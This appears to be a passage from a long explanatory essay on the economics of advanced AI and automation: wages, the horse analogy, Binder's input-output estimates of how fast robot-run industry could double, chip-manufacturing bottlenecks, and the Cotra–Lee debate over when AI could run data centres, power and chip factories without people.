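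Smith accepts that people would be in danger if AI's owners could turn energy directly into more AI, because the owners could then outbid them for fuel, electricity and even food. The 2026 repost presents the essay as a case for legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can use. Smith and Barnett largely agree on this point, although readers often treat them as opponents.

Even if compute stays scarce, workers could struggle to keep up with shifts in comparative advantage. Smith imagines that AI takes over medicine for ten years and medical schools close, but then the compute becomes more valuable elsewhere and medicine is left to people again.

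### Cheap goods and expensive land

Another reply is that if machines make everything cheaper, a person can live on less. Suppose a loaf of bread costs $2, of which $1.50 pays for labour and machinery and $0.50 for land and energy. If automation cuts the cost of labour and machinery by 90 percent, the loaf costs $0.65, and someone whose wage had fallen by two-thirds could still buy as much bread as before. But if demand from data centres then made land and energy ten times as expensive, the loaf would cost $5.15. As automation improves, the price of bread depends more on things that automation can't make.

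In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), automation raises payments for scarce things exactly when it reduces real spending on automated goods. If people respond to cheaper goods by buying many more of them, making the extra goods can use up the resources that automation saved. If people already have enough of these goods, they spend more of their money on whatever remains scarce, such as land. Korinek (2021) likewise expects the owners of land and energy to benefit most, in the long run, from machines that replace workers.

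Two centuries ago, horses were the standard example of a machine that competed with people for resources. Senior's *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) describes a farm where twenty men grow enough food for themselves and for six others who make things for the farmer. Five horses that eat as much as eight men can do the work of ten. If the farmer replaces eight of the men with the horses, the farm can support eight people making things for him instead of six. The farmer is richer, but the farm now feeds twenty people instead of twenty-six.

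Senior thought that this problem arose only with working animals, because other machines didn't consume what workers needed. AI brings the problem back indirectly, because data centres use electricity that could heat homes, and they or their solar panels can occupy land that could grow wheat. In Barnett's most extreme scenario, so many AI workers compete for land across the solar system that a person can't earn enough to buy food. Long before that, competition for land and power in a region could raise the wage its residents need to get by.

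### What happened to the horses

The economist Wassily Leontief expected human workers to lose their central role in production, as horses had lost theirs to tractors (Leontief 1983, in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*). He had already made the comparison in 1966, and it seemed prophetic by 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 percent. Unemployment then fell and mostly stayed well below that level for decades, and many economists came to regard the comparison as a failed prediction.

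Horses also stayed in work through several waves of new technology before machines replaced them. According to *learning more from horse employment history*, a horse could pull about fifty times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, but cheaper transport created so much new traffic that demand for horses held up. When a railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, daily coaches fell from 29 in 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone in 1900 could have argued that two centuries of progress had only made horses more useful. The similar record of human workers is therefore weak evidence about the effect of machines that can do everything people do.

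The internal combustion engine replaced horses at nearly all their work. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors rose to more than 4.5 million. The change was gradual because early tractors could plough but couldn't work between rows of growing crops. In 1940, most farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules.

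Comparative advantage didn't save the horses, and *learning more from horse employment history* explains why with an example. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or do 5 ton-miles of hauling, while a tractor can plough five acres or do 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor has time for another 10 ton-miles. The farmer will keep the horse only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than the horse's upkeep, which is in effect its subsistence wage.

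Cheaper feed didn't save horses either. A mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for feed. Olmstead and Rhode report that the area feeding horses and mules fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, and that farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses still became too expensive to keep. *learning more from horse employment history* suggests, in a later comment, that this was because tractors didn't reduce the cost of stables, vets or the farmer's time. It accepts that the comparison is weaker for people because AGI could make the human equivalents cheaper.

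A more basic difference is that farmers decided how many horses there would be. When horses cost more to keep than their work was worth, farmers could breed fewer. Employers don't breed workers, so a fall in demand for people would first reduce their pay rather than their numbers. Unlike horses, displaced workers can also retrain, start a business or look for the work machines do least well. That freedom helps only while some kind of work still pays enough to live on.

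Horses made a partial comeback because people like them. A 2023 industry survey reported in EquiManagement's *Business Briefs* put the American horse population at 6.7 million, about a quarter of the number of horses and mules on farms in 1918. Olmstead and Rhode note that people keep almost all of today's horses for recreation. Customers who prefer a human nurse or musician could similarly protect some jobs, because they don't see a machine as a perfect substitute. Such jobs would be an exception to the assumption that AI can replace people at everything, but there would be only as many as customers are willing to pay for.

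People, unlike horses, can also own property and vote. Those who own land or shares could live without wages. Voters can stop data centres from taking land and energy that people need, and Smith expects most governments to step in before people starve. But such protection has often been incomplete. Smith notes that agricultural companies use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and that growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Most Indians couldn't vote at the time, although the households along the Colorado can. A law that reserved farmland for food could lower the wage a person needs to survive, though it wouldn't make anyone's work more valuable.

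## Factories that can build more factories without workers

Barnett expects wages to collapse if machine workers multiply much faster than supplies of land and energy. How fast they could multiply depends on how much work it takes to build each one and the mines, power stations and factories needed to produce it. Today a shortage of people limits such growth, because a new factory needs staff. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, it would be worth reinvesting much more of their output.

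Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' growth models, compare the two situations. While machines need workers, each extra machine adds less than the last, and output per person stops rising unless technology improves. Once machines can do all the work, the returns no longer shrink. Leaving aside wear and any shortage of land:

Growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per unit of capital

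If $100 of capital produces $50 of goods a year and the owners reinvest a fifth of those goods, the economy grows by 10 percent a year. If they reinvest everything, it grows by 50 percent a year, even with no new inventions.

### Robots that build robots

Suppose that it takes 10,000 hours of robot work to build one robot and its share of the supporting machinery. Each robot works 6,000 hours a year and lasts five years. In a year, a robot builds 0.6 of a new one, while a fifth of the existing stock wears out:

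Growth rate = 6,000 ÷ 10,000 − 1 ÷ 5 = 0.4 a year

The robot doubling time, which is how long the industry needs to double its stock of robots and supporting machinery, is 0.69 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.7 years. The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which applies because new robots start building others at once. This example uses invented figures to show what determines the doubling time.

| Change to the example | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
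|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.7 years |
| A robot takes 5,000 hours to build | 1.0 | 8 months |
| A robot takes 20,000 hours to build | 0.1 | 6.9 years |
| Half of all robot hours go to making things for people | 0.1 | 6.9 years |
| Robots work one shift, 2,000 hours a year | 0 | Never |

A robot in the original example works 30,000 hours over its lifetime, close to the 31,000 that Agility plans for Digit. The industry can grow only if building a replacement takes fewer hours of work than that.

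Suppose that each new robot also needs 100 hours of a human technician's work, and that there are 1,000 technicians who each work 2,000 hours a year. They can complete at most 20,000 robots a year. If each robot lasts five years, the stock stops growing at 100,000, even though people do only 1 percent of the work. Trammell and Korinek describe the same effect in a more general model, where robots can raise the limit on output but can't remove it if making them requires people.

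### When robots can replace the people who make them

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, give an exact condition for removing that limit. They call it self-replication:

lim (η → 0) c(η, 1/ν) < 1

Here c is the cost of producing one unit of robot services, such as an hour of a robot's work, when a unit of robot services costs 1. η is the price of ordinary machinery. ν is the amount of robot-making work that one unit of robot services can do, so a unit of that work costs 1/ν when robots do it. Each kind of robot-making work has its own ν. In words, if ordinary machinery were almost free and robots did all the work, producing a unit of robot services would have to use up less than one unit.

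In one of their examples, an hour of human work can produce at most two hours of robot services, however much machinery is available. Robots must therefore do more than 50 percent as much as a person in an hour to sustain their own production. At 40 percent, an hour of robot work produces at most 0.8 hours of new robot services, compared with up to 1.2 hours at 60 percent. Below the 50 percent threshold, firms in the example never use robots and workers keep half of national income. Above it, workers' share tends to zero as long as some households save enough.

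The general theorem also assumes that robots are technically able to do every task, that some households are patient enough to keep investing, and that people don't keep shifting their spending towards human-made goods as they get richer. It doesn't require technical progress, because human work becomes scarcer and more expensive as capital accumulates, which gives firms a reason to use robots they could have used all along. Wages can still rise without limit if people remain productive enough in some occupations.

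If robots can't replicate themselves, their price rises with the wages of the people who make them. Ray and Mookherjee prove that, under some further assumptions, labour's share of income then stays above zero. Much therefore depends on whether robot-making can be automated. Even if machines could drive, cook and keep accounts, workers would keep a lasting share of income as long as making the machines still required people.

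### What every industry buys from every other

The condition shows whether robots could multiply, but not how fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's 2026 technical series, estimates the speed using input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. Car makers, for example, buy steel, electronics and electricity. Other tables record how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, and how fast they wear out.

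From these, Binder calculates the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the largest g for which the output of every industry covers inputs, replacement and expansion:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

- x is the list of every industry's yearly output.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged.
- A lists the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car.
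- D lists the equipment and buildings each industry must replace every year, per dollar of output.
- B lists the total equipment and buildings each industry needs, per dollar of yearly output.

The left side is what remains of each good after production and repairs, and the right side is what the economy needs for every industry to grow at the rate g. Labour doesn't appear because the calculation first assumes it is free.

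Suppose an economy has two industries, one making materials and the other making machines. Making $1 of materials uses up 20 cents of materials and requires $2 of machines. Making $1 of machines uses up 40 cents of materials and requires $1 of machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. If the economy makes $50 of materials and $100 of machines a year, it uses all the materials and needs a stock of $200 of machines, of which $20 wear out. After replacing those, it has $80 of new machines left to add to the stock, so it can grow by 80 ÷ 200, or 40%, a year.

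If it made $100 of materials and $50 of machines instead, it would need $250 of machines. After repairs, it would have only $25 of new machines left, enough to expand by just 10 percent a year, with $60 of materials to spare. The von Neumann rate therefore applies only to an economy with the right mix of industries.

Vienneau (2014), in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*, points out that the same calculation gives the highest rate of profit possible in an economy with zero wages. Even free labour wouldn't allow unlimited growth, because machines still take time and materials to make more machines.

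### Doubling in about a year

Using American data on about 400 industries, Binder finds that an economy with free labour could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. Binder then adds the cost of robots, at $30,000 each, and of the computing power needed to replace human thought.

| How long plants run | Doubling time with free labour | With $30,000 robots | With robots and computing ten times as costly |
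|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Staffed around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.82 years | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the year | 0.50 years | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

The cost of robots has little effect on growth because robots are a small share of what a fast-growing economy produces. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent, while construction and machinery make up 37 percent, compared with 6 percent today. Even so, making robots and computing ten times as expensive cuts the growth rate at current hours by about two-fifths, a larger effect than Binder's essay suggests in calling it not significant.

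Binder's tenfold case allows $300,000 of robots, which is close to 2026 prices. A Digit costs $200,000 and can work about 120 hours a week, so keeping one at work every hour of the week would take about $280,000 of robots. If robots could do every physical job at a person's pace, today's hardware prices would not rule out doubling in about two years. At half that pace, the cost of robots would fall outside the range Binder tests. The cost of computing is even less certain. The estimate Binder uses for the computing power needed to match a human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the central figure by ten tests only part of that range.

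The method has a good record on smaller changes. Leontief, who invented it, used such tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But in Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output would be 16 times what it is now, and an accurate five-year forecast is weak evidence that the same production recipes would hold through such a change. Binder also assumes that robots can do the work, which the tables can't show.

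All the growth rates so far are for an economy in which nobody consumes anything. Binder calculates that if half of output went to people, the economy would double every 20 months, along with the supply of goods and services for people. The calculation covers physical output, not income, so it doesn't show who would pay for those goods.

### Building time, oil and electricity

Delays matter more when growth is fast. If a factory takes a year to build, its materials sit unused for about six months on average, because builders install some at the start and others just before it opens. In an economy growing at 0.79 a year, resources tied up for two years could have multiplied almost fivefold elsewhere. The table shows how delays and energy supplies affect Binder's estimate for plants that run around the clock with $30,000 robots.

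| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No delays, present fuels | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Average delay of six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment | 0.66 | 1.1 years |
| Average delay of two years for buildings and six months for equipment | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Oil and gas extraction needs five times as much capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
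| Solar power with four hours of batteries replaces fossil fuels | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, so an average delay of a few months is possible for some factories, though most take one to two years. Oil is the resource most likely to run short. People have already extracted about half of what they can recover, and Binder estimates that building enough equipment and structures for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Metals are a smaller problem. Mining copper and nickel would take two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first few doublings, but mining is such a small part of output that this would hardly slow growth.

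Electrification would avoid the oil shortage but would require building many more power plants and batteries. The solar estimate is optimistic, since four hours of storage won't last through a night, let alone a cloudy week. More batteries would lower the growth rate further.

If delays are moderate and mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital, Binder's economy doubles in about 1.2 years. If people also consume a little under half of what is available for growth, doubling takes about 2.2 years. These adjustments matter a great deal for planning, but growth remains far above today's few percent a year.

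### Starting from the economy of today

An economy that suddenly had AGI would still have today's mix of industries, with too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. Binder models how that mix would change, using a simpler set of tables covering 71 industries. In this model, electricity generation would grow slowly, doubling in about four years and again in another two, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

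*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* reports that China's electricity production grew by about 14 percent a year from 2004 to 2007, and that South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13 percent a year at its fastest. Doubling electricity production in four years means growth of 19 percent a year, somewhat faster than China managed. Doubling it again in two years means 41 percent a year, almost three times China's rate. Only the early part of Binder's path is therefore close to something a country has done with human workers.

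At first, full automation could make physical goods more expensive, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Owners would also restart idle plants, and Binder thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Electricians' pay could rise for several years, much as workers now earn a premium for building data centres, but they would be helping to build machines that would later compete with them for work.

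### People who work under AI direction

Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar expect output to grow a great deal even before robots can do physical work well. They divide the "industrial explosion" into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers who wear cameras and microphones, much as in the society Lee imagines. AI could also plan whole factories and coordinate large projects.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that using AI to direct human workers could increase physical output about tenfold. Better guidance might double the average worker's output, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the mean. Better management might triple the average firm's output, since top firms are about three times as productive. Displaced office workers could double the number of manual workers. Together these gains multiply to about twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round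 down to ten. According to a Forethought summary, this could happen within a few years.

The estimate is probably too high for workers who have only today's equipment. Doubling a factory's workforce can't double its output if the workers have to share the same machines. In the output formula from the last section, with labour's exponent at 0.6, doubling both the number of workers and what each can do raises output 2.3-fold, not fourfold. Tripling the productivity of firms would bring the total gain to about sevenfold. The estimate may also count some of the gain twice, because some of the best firms do well by having the best workers. Even a threefold gain would be enormous, though, and people would do all the physical work behind it. Office workers could lose their jobs while the economy came to depend more than ever on manual labour.

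In the second stage, robots replace human workers. A network of factories would make parts for machines that made parts for other machines, so the whole network could reproduce even though no individual robot would build a copy of itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom. Smaller things tend to reproduce faster, and Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They treat days or weeks as a limit on how fast robot populations might eventually double. The animals show that complex physical systems can reproduce that quickly, but they are poor evidence that anyone could design industrial machines to do so.

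### Two other routes to a one-year doubling

To estimate the speed of the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar start with American manufacturing, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (they write "billions", evidently by mistake). If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing would need about two years to produce as much capital as it already had. They then lengthen the estimate to allow for slow construction and the cost of labour, and shorten it to allow for night shifts and better management by AI, which brings it to about one year or less.

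One weakness of this estimate is that the $5.4 trillion excludes the mines, railways and power stations that factories need to reproduce. Another is that much of what manufacturers make, such as food and medicine, can't be used to build factories. Binder deals with both problems by using tables to trace each purchase through the whole supply chain.

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate is close to Binder's payback calculation. A robot costing $100,000 that did the work of six manual workers earning $40,000 each would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 covers only a short period of using an existing factory, and a rapidly growing industry has to build new ones. If factory owners normally spread construction costs over ten years, doubling the industry in one year makes that part of the cost ten times as large. This raises the estimate to between one and two years, though cheap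 AI engineering and management could bring it back to about one. They trust this method less than their other one, and conclude more cautiously that the first doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

The agreement between these estimates and Binder's counts for less because the work was not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the manufacturing method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on the input-output work. Trammell and Korinek describe a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, in which growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 percent a year once robots are cheap enough to replace workers, so output doubles in just under two years. This is similar to Binder's result, but Hanson assumed that the cost of effective capital halves every two years, whereas Binder assumes no technical progress.

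If robots also became cheaper to make, growth would speed up. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots might double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three last a year each. The next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. If this pattern never slowed, the number of robots would become infinite within six years. That is impossible, so limits on energy, materials or the speed of physical processes would eventually have to slow growth.

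### Chip factories

An industry that can't keep up could slow the others, and chip-making is the most obvious candidate. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says that chip-making probably has the longest delays of any process by which AI could improve itself. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States, estimates the effect of AI that does all desk work at ten times human speed. Over the next two to three years, it estimates, growth in capacity for the most advanced chips would rise only from 14 percent a year to about 17 or 18 percent, even with capable humanoid robots. At 18 percent, capacity doubles in a little over four years.

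Better engineering ideas can't eliminate most of the delays in producing advanced chips. ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver one. A silicon wafer can take months to pass through thousands of processing steps. Manufacturers then have to study the defects, adjust the process and run more wafers, which has historically taken one to two years for the newest chips. Humanoid robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything in an advanced chip factory except maintenance and repairs.

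The engineer calls the estimate a guess based on experience, and it covers only the first few years, when Binder also expects slow growth. The main conflict comes later, because for the economy to double every year, chip production would have to keep pace or each chip would have to support more work. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that chip factories cost little compared with what buyers already spend on AI hardware, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. But a shortage can do a lot of damage even when the scarce item is a small share of spending, as with oil in the 1970s.

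Long construction times alone wouldn't prevent yearly doubling, because manufacturers could start many factories at once. If a chip factory took three years to build, they would need seven times as much capacity under construction as in operation. That would be possible only if ASML and its suppliers had already expanded on a similar scale, and Binder's tables don't show that they could.

Better chips could make up much of the difference. Davidson and Hadshar say the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If each chip improved at that rate while the number of chips grew by 18 percent a year, total computing power would grow by about 67 percent a year and double in 16 months. This would not increase the supply of the simpler chips that control motors and sensors. The engineer expects total chip output to grow by no more than about 9 percent a year. Robot makers could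 divert chips from phones and cars for a while, but an industry that doubled every year would soon need more chips than this could supply.

### Slow adoption

New technology often takes decades to spread, and firms may be slow to use AGI even when it works. Binder argues that this would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. Since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, a few more years hardly change the forecast. Binder also expects AI to spread faster than cars or railways did, because firms could hire AI workers much as they hire skilled people.

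A delay of a few years may barely change a forecast for the century, but it would give warehouse workers time to retrain and governments time to change their tax systems. A government could also ban automated factories. Binder thinks a ban would eventually fail because some other country would accept the profits and the military advantage, but input-output tables provide no evidence for this political prediction. Vasco Grilo, reposting Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

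### One human task in twenty

Some tasks may take much longer to automate than others. Binder argues that a few such tasks wouldn't prevent rapid growth, because workers could move to them from the tasks that had been automated. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

Suppose 100 workers are divided equally among twenty tasks. If machines take over nineteen of the tasks, the 95 workers who did them move to the last one. That task then has 100 workers instead of five, so the economy can produce twenty times as much, provided that machines expand the other nineteen tasks to match. At one doubling a year, the economy would take between four and five years to grow twentyfold. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

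The argument depends on people being able to switch jobs. If the last task is adjusting chip-making equipment in Taiwan, most truck drivers can't simply take it up. If only one in ten of the 95 displaced workers can learn it, the number doing the task would rise from 5 to 14.5, and output could grow only 2.9-fold, or about one and a half doublings. AI could speed up training, and the engineer at Samsung thinks technicians would be among the easier shortages to solve, since entry-level courses take as little as eight to ten weeks. But a short course doesn't replace tacit knowledge that took years to acquire.

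Customers may always want human babysitters and singers, but their work isn't a bottleneck, because a steel mill can expand without it.

Even if Binder is right about the twentyfold growth, the economy would need people throughout that growth, just as the warehouse still needed its last two packers.

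## Running chips, power and mines without people

In her debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee doesn't dispute it. AI would reach her milestone of self-sufficiency when it no longer needed any people to sustain it.

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

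The milestone depends on both what AI can do and what people let it do. If AI could run every power plant but utilities kept their human crews, AI could still lose its electricity if those crews suddenly died. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra treats this as a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to automate their work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

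### What would fail first

If everyone disappeared tomorrow, electricity would probably fail first, within days or weeks. Grid operators keep supply equal to demand, crews repair lines after storms, and coal stations run out of fuel unless trains bring more. Data centres make the operators' job harder, because a single site can draw hundreds of megawatts and its demand can swing rapidly, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026). Large sites usually have batteries and diesel generators, but only enough fuel for a short outage. A site with its own solar panels and batteries could last much longer.

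Cooling would be the next problem. Pumps wear out, filters clog and pipes leak, and chips that lose their cooling soon have to shut down. The servers would fail more slowly. If a tenth of the working servers broke down each year and nobody repaired them, 59 percent would still work after five years and 35 percent after ten. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could at first make their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. If each server could run twice as many copies, the 35 percent left after ten years could run 70 percent of the original number.

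The loss of chip factories would take longest to matter, because existing chips would keep working after production ended. But without new chips, AI systems would eventually have nothing to run on. Chip production depends on a long chain of companies. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that one company dominates the supply of chips for the best AI systems and another dominates their manufacture, in factories that need components from still other firms. Those factories also depend on makers of silicon wafers and on mines that supply very pure quartz. If any essential supplier stopped, chip production would stop too once stocks ran out, however well automated the other companies were. The paper adds that AI would depend less on this chain if capable systems came to need much less computing power.

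### Looking, carrying and repairing

In data centres and chip factories, machines that only inspect or carry things have made the most progress. Fortune (2026) reports that robot dogs already patrol data centres. Since April 2026, two robot dogs have inspected the floor of pumps and pipes beneath a GlobalFoundries chip factory in Singapore. They have walked about 900 kilometres, made more than 90,000 inspections and completed 99 percent of their missions, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). Software can help interpret what such machines find, and *Can AI Run Its Own Data Centers?* (Dam, 2026) describes its use in predictive maintenance, which identifies equipment that is likely to fail.

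The equipment also has to be repaired. Microsoft Research says data centre repairs require many technicians and take hours to days. It is developing robots that plug in cables, clean optical fibres and handle the small modules that connect fibres to machines.

Meta is testing similar robots at sites in Iowa and Ohio. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they connect cables, restart servers and reseat hardware. Some of Meta's robots already move server racks and track inventory, but Techstrong IT reports that those on trial for repairs need human supervision and can be slower than technicians. These tests show that companies want to automate the work, but not yet that a data centre could run for a month without people.

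Outside the data centre, machines do best at repetitive work on a prepared site. Ten 72-ton robots are driving nearly 1,000 steel beams a day into the ground within marked-off areas of a Louisiana solar farm, according to eWeek's *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*. The farm will help power Hyperion, Meta's largest data-centre project. Repairing power lines after a storm is harder to automate because the crew has to work wherever the damage is. Lee's examples of hard jobs, such as climbing telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces, also involve unprepared sites. In transport, Lee expects people to keep unloading driverless trucks.

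### The maintenance of chip machines

Machines already do most of the production work in chip factories, but people still maintain the equipment, supply it with parts and look after the building, the Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) reports. Much of this work is preventive maintenance: inspecting, cleaning and replacing parts before they fail. Semiconductor Engineering's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* says this maintenance is labour-intensive and relies on experience.

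Samsung wants robots to take over the maintenance of its chip-making equipment. Its chip division has set up a robotics team that plans to choose partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into factories from 2028. Preventive maintenance will probably come first, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*. In March 2026 the company showed a video in which a wheeled robot brings parts to a faulty machine and a humanoid takes the parts and inspects the machine. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) describes the video as part of a roadmap, so it is evidence of Samsung's intentions rather than its robots' abilities. Samsung also plans to make humanoids itself, on a production line in the city of Gumi, according to its *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026).

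Other chip makers are at a similar stage. GlobalFoundries will start testing the humanoid robot Atlas in early 2027 to find out which jobs it can do. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are working on a common way to charge mobile robots, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*.

The industry's forecast is slower than Samsung's plans. SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment makers, and two Korean organisations surveyed 79 representatives of companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. About half thought it would take ten years to automate preventive maintenance, and the average answer was 8.23 years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*. That average is within Cotra's ten years, but it covers only one kind of work in one part of the supply chain. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with her view that adoption would take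 no more than a couple of years once the technology was ready, because SEMI says that technology isn't what holds the industry back.

According to SEMI, the main obstacle is that equipment makers designed their machines for human hands and use incompatible data formats. Shim, in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, reports that more than 97 percent of component logistics is unsuited to robots, so even a capable robot might struggle to unpack the part it is meant to install. SEMI writes standards for the industry, which gives it a reason to see standards as the solution. Robots that complete well under half of their tasks in tests would have trouble with a delicate machine even if all packaging and connectors were standardized.

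Samsung's target of unstaffed chip factories by 2030 therefore looks ambitious. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, links the target to a costly dispute over bonuses. A strike by technicians can idle a factory worth billions of dollars, which gives an employer a reason to replace them even if their wages are a small share of costs.

### Know-how that travels with people

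Experience matters in this work because much of the knowledge it requires is tacit. Lee's example was a chip industry whose workers have vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, faced a milder version of this problem when it built a factory in Arizona. It had its own designs and procedures, but in 2023 it delayed production to 2025 because too few local workers knew how to install the equipment. AnandTech's *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* reports that the company sent hundreds of people from Taiwan to help. SemiAnalysis puts TSMC's workforce at more than 83,000, close to 90 percent of them Taiwanese, so the company had many experienced workers to draw on.

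By May 2025 the factory was in production and employed about 3,000 people, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025). The delay supports Lee's claim that documents aren't enough, but the recovery shows that newcomers can learn fairly quickly from people who have the know-how. CSET's *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High Skilled Foreign Talent* argues that on-the-job training and mentoring are the best way to pass it on, which wouldn't be possible in the industry Lee imagines because it has lost all its mentors.

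Cotra expects companies to train AI on the technicians' work while the technicians are still there, because automating it would be profitable, so her forecast doesn't require AI to restart an abandoned factory. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by itself. Lee would very probably be right if people vanished in 2026, but by 2036 robots might have worked beside technicians for eight years.

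Lee questions how profitable it would be to automate chip factories. A leading-edge factory can cost more than $20 billion, according to McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent*, or more than $2 billion a year spread over ten years. If 3,000 workers cost $100,000 each a year, replacing all of them would save $300 million a year, which is useful but small compared with the cost of the building and its machines. Cotra answers that the main gain would come from building more factories, because TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Lee accepts that more factories would be very profitable, but he suspects that the scarce resource is expertise that is hard to write down, and that most of the routine work is already automated.

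TSMC's description of a technician's job in Arizona gives Lee some support. The company says technicians make urgent decisions that affect how many chips work and how multi-million-dollar machines perform. TSMC has reason to make the job sound important on a recruitment page, but the skill needed for such decisions would make technicians harder to replace than people who only move boxes.

The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out to Cotra that companies have a strong incentive to automate chip factories, but much less to automate thousands of small suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, because companies trained them on a broad range of text. If robots follow the same pattern, companies won't need a separate project to automate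 each mine or valve factory.

### Robot bodies or robot minds

Cotra thinks humanoids are of little use today mainly because their control software is poor. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, especially their hands, and that they use too much energy and break too often. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's gains in XDOF's tests came from better software alone, which is some evidence for Cotra's view on dexterity, but the better software did not make motors and fingers last longer.

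Much of the gap between ten years and fifty depends on whether the robots of 2026 count as the start of the scale-up. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. If manufacturers make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double production every year, they will have made 100 million by the end of 2036 and a billion during 2040. That is within Lee's range and close to Cotra's forecast. But Lee doesn't think anyone has built the prototype yet, so in his view the 10 to 20 years have not started.

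He bases his caution on machines that seemed nearly ready. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not a common sight. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of situations about ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. These cases are good evidence that reliable machines can take a long time to spread. The delay may be shorter for chip factories, whose owners control the site and, as Cotra notes, don't have to win over consumers.

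Even if manufacturers made enough robots, the robots could still depend on people for repairs. Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If 100 million robots each broke down once a week and each repair took a technician two hours, the repairs would require five million technicians working 40-hour weeks. If each robot broke down only once a year, about 96,000 technicians would be enough.

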